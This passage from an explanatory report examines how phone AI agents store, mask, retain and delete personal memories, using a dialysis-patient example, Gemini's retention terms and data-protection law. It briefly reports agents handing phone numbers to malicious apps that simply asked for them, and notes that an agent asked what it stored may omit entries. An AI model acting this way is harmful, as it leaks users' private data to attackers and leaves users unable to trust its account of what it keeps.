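Nobody has shown how much keeping memory on the phone and masking what leaves it drain the battery. Chen and colleagues timed their model on a data-centre chip, Xue and colleagues counted tokens, and Yi and colleagues used an emulator. The drain probably depends on when the work is done, since an agent can update a profile overnight but has to check a screen while the user waits.

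Local processing also favours people with recent phones. Siri AI works on the iPhone 15 Pro and later, but the only iPhones that can use Apple's most powerful on-device model are the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max.

If the only copy of a profile is on one phone, it disappears when the phone breaks. With MemPrivacy, the user would lose the local database, and neither the user nor the company could interpret placeholders such as ADDRESS_1 in the remaining cloud memory. A backup solves this but puts a copy somewhere else. One compromise is to sync the data between the user's devices with end-to-end encryption, so that servers pass it on but only those devices can read it. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* describes this approach for the data that personalises Siri's suggestions.

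### What local memory does not stop

A thief who has watched the owner enter the PIN can get past the phone's encryption and might find MemPrivacy's database as well as a profile. The database lists the user's most private details, sorted by type and sensitivity. The published algorithm saves every masked value there, apparently including passwords, although a policy table in the same paper bars storing passwords in any database.

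Keeping memory on the phone also doesn't protect it from an app that can read the screen. Android lets users grant this access to tools such as screen readers for blind people, and a malicious app can ask for it too. The malicious app could copy the user's home address as the agent types it, or the whole profile when the user opens the list of memories. Separate encrypted stores like Samsung's don't prevent this, because the phone has to decrypt the text to show it.

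Local storage also doesn't stop the agent from giving data away. The malicious apps that Wu and colleagues built simply asked for a phone number, and the agents usually typed it in. Masking might not have helped, because if a cloud model's instructions had the phone enter PHONE_1 in the form, the phone would replace the placeholder with the real number, as it does in a taxi company's form.

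## Seeing, correcting and deleting what is stored

Local storage and masking don't keep every unwanted detail out of a profile, so users also need a way to find and remove what an agent has stored about them. Suppose the dialysis patient deletes the entry "goes to the clinic on Thursdays" from the agent's list of memories. By then the agent may have summarised the entry, indexed it, saved steps that depend on it and sent it to a cloud model several times. Deleting the entry removes none of these derived copies unless the developer has built the agent to find them.

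### What the user needs to see

A list of memories is useful only if it is complete. The agents in MyPhoneBench had to put everything they saved on one screen, but an agent can also hold task records and saved steps that never appear in such a list. Asking the agent what it has stored does not replace a complete list, because the model may leave things out of its answer.

The sentence alone also doesn't let a user judge whether an entry is right. A fuller record might look like this:

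- **Entry:** goes to the clinic on Thursdays
- **Origin:** inferred from 11 taxi rides between 3 September and 12 November
- **Last used:** 19 November, for a taxi request
- **Sent to:** the cloud model, 14 times
- **Used to write:** two other entries

The origin shows the user that the agent guessed, and the last line shows what else must be deleted. Nobody could work out either fact from undated entries like Me-Agent's.

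Companies rarely describe their memory systems in one place. Mila, a Quebec research institute, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, have published a template for doing so, the Agent Memory System Card. According to WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release about the project, a completed card lists what a system remembers, how information enters and leaves, where it is stored and what users can view, edit and delete. The same project produced HEAMS, which tests memory systems on privacy, security, user control, performance and efficiency. *HEAMS* reports that in the first experiments, a good performance score did not necessarily predict good behaviour on the other measures.

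### Where one deleted entry can survive

| Place | What could remain | What deletion has to do | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source records | Eleven taxi bookings to Mill Lane | Remove them, or stop the agent from drawing the same conclusion again | Run the profile update again and see whether the entry returns |
| Summaries | "Has regular medical appointments" | Delete or rewrite every entry based on the deleted one | Follow the links between entries and search for paraphrases |
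| Embeddings | The list of numbers for the sentence | Remove it from the search index and the files behind it | Search with similar sentences and inspect the files |
| Saved action sequences | A step that types "31 Mill Lane" | Blank out the address or delete the sequence | Search the saved steps for the address |
| Provider logs | A copy for each request that retrieved the entry | Delete the copies or let them expire | Inspect the provider's servers |
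| Backups | The whole memory as it was last week | Overwrite old backups and repeat the deletion after any restore | Restore a backup on a test system |
| Trained weights | A tendency to repeat the fact or act on it | Retrain or adjust the model | Compare it with a model that never saw the record |

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) surveys 180 sources on this problem, up to 10 November 2026. It covers agents that serve one person over time and learn from experience by changing their memories, instructions, skills or model weights. In one example, a scheduling assistant remembers a medical restriction. The company hosting the memory can see the assistant look up the restriction, a booking service can see the time the assistant chooses, and a later session can recover the restriction from a summary.

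The survey found direct evidence only in controlled tests of memory, and all nine direct studies that the researchers used to check their search concerned memory. For the other places an agent can learn, such as its instructions and weights, they relied on methods tested in other settings. Nobody has yet shown a withdrawn fact disappearing from all seven places in the table, in a phone agent or any other assistant.

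### Source records and summaries

If the agent deletes the entry but keeps the bookings it was based on, its next profile update can recreate the entry. In a system like MobiMem, which updates its profile continuously, the entry could return within hours.

Deleting the bookings solves this until the patient takes more rides. The agent could instead keep a note not to infer clinic visits, but the note would reveal what the user wanted to hide. Storing the note as a hash, a scrambled code that can't be turned back into text, would hide it. However, a hash matches only identical text, so the agent could still save "has treatment every Thursday". A broad rule such as "save nothing about health" reveals less about the user and blocks more, as long as the agent recognises that the rides relate to health.

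Summaries are harder to find because they may not share a word with the original. From the clinic entry, a model might have written "has regular medical appointments" and "is usually busy on Thursday evenings". The agent can find both only if it recorded which entries it used for each new one, a record known as lineage or provenance. With that record, deletion could work as follows:

1. The agent marks the deleted entry and everything based on it, including summaries of summaries.
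2. It deletes the marked entries that have no other source.
3. It rewrites the rest from their remaining sources. If the user also has a choir practice on Thursdays, "is usually busy on Thursday evenings" can stay.
4. It compares the rewritten entries with the deleted one, in case the remaining sources still give the fact away.

Step 3 requires another call to a language model, and in step 4 the agent may have to delete more than the user asked. Without lineage, the agent has to guess which entries are related, so it may search too narrowly and miss copies, or search too broadly and delete useful information. Lin and colleagues ran small experiments to test how derived copies go undetected when lineage is missing and how much broad deletion reduces usefulness.

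### Embeddings and saved steps

Someone who has an embedding and can run the model that made it can test guesses about the original text. For example, they can compute the embedding of "has dialysis on Thursdays" and see whether it closely matches the one they have. An embedding is therefore still personal data after its text has been deleted. Some search databases first mark an embedding as deleted, so that searches skip it, and remove it from the disk later. An empty search result doesn't show that the embedding has been removed, so a check has to include the database's files.

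Saved action sequences are easier to search because they usually contain exact values. If the agent saved the steps for booking a taxi, one step may be to type "31 Mill Lane". The developer can replace the address with a blank and keep the rest of the procedure, as MobileGPT does with contact names from the start. But a search for "clinic" would miss this step, because it contains only the address from the entry.

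### Logs and backups

Each request that retrieved the clinic entry may have left a copy in the provider's logs. Once the user deletes the entry, the agent stops adding copies, so the user can work out when the last one should expire. If the agent last sent the entry on 19 November and the provider keeps logs for 30 days, the last copy should be gone by 19 December. Any copy the provider moved elsewhere, for human review or a fraud investigation, follows a different schedule.

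Companies generally replace backups on a schedule instead of editing them, so a deleted entry stays in old backups until they are replaced. The greater danger is that if a server fails and the company loads last week's backup, every entry users have deleted since then returns. The company can prevent this by keeping a separate list of deleted entries and deleting them again after each restore. The list needs only the entries' identifiers.

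Another deletion method is to encrypt each user's memory, or each entry, with its own key and then destroy the key. This makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable at once, including those in backups. It works only if the backups don't also contain the key, and it doesn't affect summaries stored under a different key or copies already sent to an app.

### Trained weights

If a provider trains its model on users' requests, the model's weights may also encode the clinic visits. The weights don't hold this information in a single place, as a database row would. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without the user's records, but that is far too expensive to do for every deletion request. Machine unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model to behave as though it had not been trained on the data, but traces may remain.

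It is easier to limit what the weights learn in the first place. Differential privacy does this by adding random noise during training. In its simplest form, it guarantees that changing one record alters the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^*ε*. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. With *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns very little about any single record.

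The clinic visits are not a single record, though. As Lin and colleagues explain, if a fact affects *k* records, the general guarantee for the fact weakens from *ε* to *kε*. Fifty Thursday rides with *ε* = 0.1 each give *kε* = 5, and e⁵ is about 148. Most practical methods also allow a small probability *δ* that the guarantee fails, and this grows to

*δ* Σ e^(*jε*), summed from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1.

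If *δ* is one in a million for a single ride, it becomes about one in 700 for fifty rides. A guarantee that is strong for one taxi ride may therefore be weak for the routine. A developer can set the noise to protect all of a person's rides together, but that usually takes more noise and makes the model less useful.

### Checking that the entry is gone

The survey recommends matching the check to what the company claims, because "deleted" can mean three different things:

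- The agent no longer uses the entry. A tester can ask related questions and watch what the agent does.
- No copies or summaries remain. A tester has to inspect the stores directly.
- The entry won't come back. A tester has to restore a backup, let the agent record new tasks and look again.

An ordinary user can perform only the first check, and passing it doesn't establish the other two. The agent may still hold an entry that it has stopped reading. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes a design that does this openly. When the model "forgets" the result of an earlier step, it replaces the result with a short note and keeps the exact original in a recoverable archive. This is a sensible way to save space in the model's input, but a privacy button labelled "forget" would mislead users if it worked the same way.

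The first check also has a statistical limit. If a tester asks *n* separate questions and the fact never appears, the true rate at which it appears could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

with 95% confidence. That is 14% after 20 questions and 3% after 100. Even these figures apply only to the kinds of question asked. An agent might never mention the clinic and still avoid suggesting dinner on a Thursday.

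A stronger test compares an agent that deleted the clinic entry with a copy that never had it but otherwise has the same history. If deletion worked, nobody should be able to tell from their behaviour which is which. Developers can also plant an invented fact, such as a weekly visit to a building that doesn't exist, let the agent use it for a month, delete it and search every store for traces. The building's invented name makes exact copies easy to find, but the search could still miss a summary such as "busy on Thursdays".

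Outside auditors could run these tests on a company's servers. Memory stored on the phone is easier to inspect in principle, but the user would still need an expert or a good tool to look through the files.

### Correcting an entry

Users may want to correct an entry that is partly wrong. For example, a woman who takes her father to dialysis may want the agent to remember the Thursday rides but remove its mistaken record that she has kidney disease. If she edits the entry, the agent also has to update anything it based on the old version, such as suggestions of low-potassium restaurants.

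The correction also has to survive new evidence. After ten more Thursdays at the clinic, an agent that only counts rides will have more support for the wrong conclusion. One solution is to label the correction as the user's own statement and stop inferences from overriding it. PAHF, a system Lin and colleagues discuss, asks the user to clarify before it acts and accepts corrections afterwards. It saves both in a memory that can change its next action, but this only helps if the user notices the error.

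An agent should also let users mark a stored detail as wrong without asking them for the right answer. Otherwise every correction adds to the profile, as in the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues.

### Retention limits

Most people will never review their stored memories one by one. A retention limit deletes entries automatically.

**Fixed expiry** deletes every entry after a set time, such as 90 days. The rule is easy to explain and check, but it works poorly for routines. Suppose the source records expire too, and the agent needs three new rides before it infers the clinic visits again. The entry disappears on day 90 and returns about three weeks later, so the profile contains it for 90 of every 111 days, or 81% of the time. If the source records don't expire, the agent may infer the entry again almost immediately.

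**Expiry by sensitivity** gives each kind of information its own time limit, perhaps a week for health and a year for a favourite music app. This requires the agent to classify every entry correctly. It could recognise "goes to the clinic on Thursdays" as health information but miss "takes a taxi to 31 Mill Lane on Thursdays", which may describe the same trip. MemPrivacy, for example, puts habits in its least sensitive level. A summary should expire no later than the first of its sources to expire. If harmless entries combine into a sensitive conclusion, the conclusion needs a shorter limit than any of them.

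**Fading** lowers an entry's strength while the agent doesn't use it. With a half-life of *h* days, the strength after *d* days without use is

*s* = 2^(−*d*/*h*)

and the agent deletes the entry when *s* falls below a threshold. With a half-life of 30 days and a threshold of 0.1, an unused entry lasts about 100 days. Each use returns its strength to 1.

Fading suits an assistant that should drop old interests, but it keeps the entries that reveal most. The clinic entry comes up every week, so its strength never falls below 0.85, while an entry about a nut allergy, used once for a dinner in spring, is gone by autumn. If every retrieval counts as use, a request for a taxi to the airport could renew the clinic entry just because both concern taxis. Some designs use strength only to rank entries in a search, so a faded entry is harder to retrieve but still on the disk.

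| Rule | Clinic visits while they continue | Clinic visits after treatment ends | An allergy mentioned once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry, 90 days | Deleted, then inferred again | Gone within 90 days of the last entry | Gone after 90 days |
| By sensitivity, one week for health | Gone after a week if recognised as health | Gone within a week | Gone after a week |
| Fading, 30-day half-life | Kept indefinitely | Gone about 100 days after the last use | Gone after about 100 days |

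None of these rules handles the allergy well, because the entry's value doesn't depend on how recent it is or how often it comes up. An agent could ask before deleting such an entry, or let the user pin it.

The published results for MobA, Me-Agent and MobiMem don't compare the agent with and without an expiry rule, so any loss of usefulness has to be judged from less direct evidence. In *FingerTip 20K*, GPT-4.1 guessed users' intentions better from their most relevant past requests than from their latest ones. This suggests that a short limit would make an agent somewhat less useful, since it leaves only recent requests. Tests by Xue and colleagues also suggest a loss, because two memory systems that deleted little answered the most questions about a year of phone use.

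Forgetting can also make an agent cheaper to run. In a software-debugging task followed by an unrelated one, Franke's agent finished with 231,951 tokens in its input, compared with 912,492 for an agent that kept everything, and cost about a third as much to run. Both passed the main tests. Franke's agent took 17% longer, and in a different pair of tasks forgetting saved nothing. These were single cases, and the agent could recover anything it had put away, so they show that a model can work with less in its input but not that it can do without the data.

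### What Google keeps from Gemini

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying questions and answers cover the company's screen automation as well as its chatbot. Google collects the user's requests, the steps Gemini takes to carry them out, and information about the apps on the phone. With the user's permission, it also collects contacts, call and message logs, and screen contents.

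During screen automation, Gemini takes screenshots, which can include anything visible in the app. If the Keep activity setting is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. Google says that reviewers see a subset of chats in general, but it doesn't give the share of screenshots they see. It advises users not to use screen automation for tasks involving sensitive information. Ordering a taxi home from a dialysis clinic arguably involves sensitive information, though few people would think of that when ordering one.

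| Data | How long Google keeps it | After the user deletes their Gemini activity |
|---|---|---|
| Saved activity | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely | Deleted |
| Chats that reviewers have seen | Up to three years | Kept |
| Temporary chats, and chats while saving is off | About two months, previously 72 hours | Never appeared in the activity |
| Instructions the user gave Gemini to remember | Until the user deletes them | The user deletes them separately |
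| Data from Gemini's remote browser and computer | Until the user deletes it in the task settings | Kept |
| Details Gemini gave to other apps | Depends on each app's policy | Kept |

Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers, so deleting the account's activity doesn't delete those chats. But pictures in them can still identify people. A screenshot of a taxi booking can show a name, "14 Elm Street" and "31 Mill Lane", and a copy could last for three years after the user has deleted everything they can see.

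Google's location protection has a similar gap. Before saving a location with the user's activity, Google replaces the exact position with an area of more than three square kilometres that contains at least 1,000 users. It doesn't do this for places named in the conversation, so "get me a taxi from 31 Mill Lane" keeps the exact address.

### When saving is off

With Keep activity off, new chats don't appear in the user's activity, and Google doesn't train its models on them. It still uses them to respond and to protect the service, with help from human reviewers. Users could easily trigger one exception by sending feedback about an answer. Google then also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. A complaint about a badly booked taxi could therefore preserve details of the trip for that long.

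Google changed two of these terms in November 2026. People who refused to let Google train on their chats used to lose their history too, but new settings arriving over the following weeks separate the two choices, according to *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026). But Google now keeps chats held while history is off for up to two months instead of 72 hours, according to *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (Dellinger, 2026).

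If someone asks Gemini for a taxi to the clinic every Thursday, Google holds at most one of those requests at a time under a 72-hour limit, while a two-month limit lets eight or nine accumulate, enough to show the routine. Google's stated reasons for keeping the chats, such as answering users and protecting its services, have not changed. *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company did not answer a question about what prompted the longer period. The same article gives 30 days as the usual limit for temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Anthropic's Claude.

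People who had already turned off Keep activity will find both new settings off. Those who had it on will still have history on and can decide about training separately. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announces a similar choice for the history of Search, Maps and Shopping. Opting out of training keeps future data out of the model's weights but deletes nothing from the history, which for Maps may include the same trips to Mill Lane.

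### Viewing and deleting what Gemini knows

Gemini has a memory summary, which some users can open in the settings or by asking "What do you know about me?" They can add details to it, fix mistakes, delete lines or turn it off. When memory is on, Gemini also draws on past chats, including sensitive information in them. Google tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using something from it. Someone who wants Gemini to forget something should therefore check at least the summary, the chats behind it and any instructions they asked Gemini to save.

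If a user has connected Gmail to Gemini and deletes a clinic's appointment letter from Gmail, Gemini's answers may not change until days later. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't remove what Gemini has already saved from it.

Users have two main ways to check what the agent did. They can watch a task live and take over, and they can later review saved requests on Google's My Activity page, where they can also delete them. If saving is off, the requests don't appear there, although Google still keeps the chats for a time. The more private setting therefore leaves users with less to inspect. Android's Privacy Dashboard shows a timeline of when apps used permissions such as location, the camera and the microphone, but not which memory entry an agent retrieved or what it typed into a form.

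Users can also create a copy themselves by sharing a chat in which Gemini operated an app. Anyone with the link can open the copy, so Google advises checking the page for private information before sharing.

### Deletion in other assistants

Deletion can be delayed or incomplete at Meta as well as at Google. Meta warns users that its chatbot, Meta AI, may still refer to a deleted detail if they have talked about it recently. A likely reason is that the detail is still in the recent conversation, which the model can read without using its stored memory.

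*One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports from OpenAI's help pages that ChatGPT's memory summary of a deleted conversation can remain for another 30 days. Both examples come from chatbots, where the user at least knows which conversation contained the detail. A phone agent may have inferred it from eleven taxi rides, which the user would not think of as telling the agent anything.

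### What the law requires

In the EU, the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including inferences, whether right or wrong. A company that stores the entry "goes to the clinic on Thursdays" must therefore give the user a copy on request, correct it if it is inaccurate and, in many circumstances, erase it. It normally has one month to respond. If it has passed the entry to others, it must also tell them about the correction or erasure unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The law sets no fixed retention period, but a company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires.

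EU law gives health data extra protection and usually requires explicit consent to process it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Records of regular taxi rides to a dialysis clinic could qualify, even if none of them mentions health. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory feature in the EU and the UK, so users there can withdraw that consent.

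These rights also belong to people who never used the agent, such as the father whose daughter takes him to dialysis, or a sister whose name the agent saved. To use them, they would first have to find out that the entry exists. They would generally have no claim against the relative whose phone stores it, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities.

The law is less settled on trained weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must assess each case. Regulators have only begun to issue guidance on agents. In July 2026 the French regulator, CNIL, and the country's AI and Digital Council published a joint note that lists persistent memory as one of four risk areas, along with opaque chains of services, errors that spread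 from step to step, and uncertainty about which company is responsible. The note is exploratory and sets no requirements, according to *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026), a summary by the software company Unless.

The UK kept much the same rights after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that a company answering an access request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. If a memory doesn't record which entries were derived from which, a company might argue that finding every derived copy goes beyond such a search.

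China's Personal Information Protection Law also gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data, and it requires companies to delete data without being asked once it has served its purpose or the user withdraws consent. The law treats both health information and a person's movements as sensitive, so the Mill Lane rides would need the user's separate consent even if no one inferred the illness from them. If deletion is technically difficult, the company may continue to store and secure the data but must stop using it for anything else.
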